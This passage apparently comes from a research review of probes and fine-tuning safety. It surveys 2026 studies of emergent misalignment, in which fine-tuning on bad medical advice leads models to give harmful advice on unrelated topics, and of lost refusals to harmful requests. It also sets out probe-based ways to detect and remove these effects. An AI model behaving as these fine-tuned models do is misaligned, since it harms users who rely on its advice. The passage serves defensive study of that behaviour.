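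These studies didn't test probes on models fine-tuned for medicine or law. The closest evidence comes from Chhabra and colleagues, who found that the original refusal direction separated harmful from harmless prompts less well at layer 13 after medical fine-tuning. Medical questions can also cause false alarms even without fine-tuning. At their default threshold, Tsatsos's probes flagged 29–42% of harmless prompts that sounded harmful, so a hospital should set its threshold using real clinical questions.

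Probes can also help before training begins. Goodfire's *probe based data attribution* used one to find the examples that taught OLMo 2 7B to comply with certain harmful requests it had previously refused. Removing those examples and retraining reduced the behaviour by 63% without harming general performance.

### Broad misbehaviour after narrow fine-tuning

Fine-tuning a model on harmful examples from one field, such as bad medical advice, can make it behave badly on unrelated subjects too, which researchers call emergent misalignment. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) distinguishes this from a loss of refusals, because the model may give harmful advice in response to an innocent question. A defence that only restores refusals could therefore miss it.

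Some evidence suggests that different fine-tunes change a model in similar places. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) found a direction associated with misbehaviour in each of several fine-tuned models and ranked their attention heads. Three of the top five heads were in the same locations in every model. However, the same heads might also rank highly after harmless fine-tuning, and a shared location doesn't show that the heads cause the behaviour or do the same job in each model.

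*What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) compared activations before and after narrow fine-tuning. The changes on training prompts and on unrelated test prompts had moderate to high overlap, which may help explain why misalignment spreads. Activations from before fine-tuning also predicted which test questions would later produce misaligned answers, so part of the pattern was already present in the original model.

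In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) reproduced emergent misalignment but found that it depended heavily on superficial features of the training data. Sudden changes in the LoRA weights, which earlier work had treated as a sign of misalignment, didn't consistently match the model's behaviour. When they controlled for answer length, the rapid recovery reported after a little corrective training largely disappeared.

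These findings don't yet place emergent misalignment at a particular depth. To locate it, researchers could fine-tune one copy of a model on bad medical advice and another on good advice of the same length and style, then swap their weights a few layers at a time. If a block of layers from the first copy made the second misbehave on unrelated subjects, that would be much stronger evidence than a shared list of attention heads.
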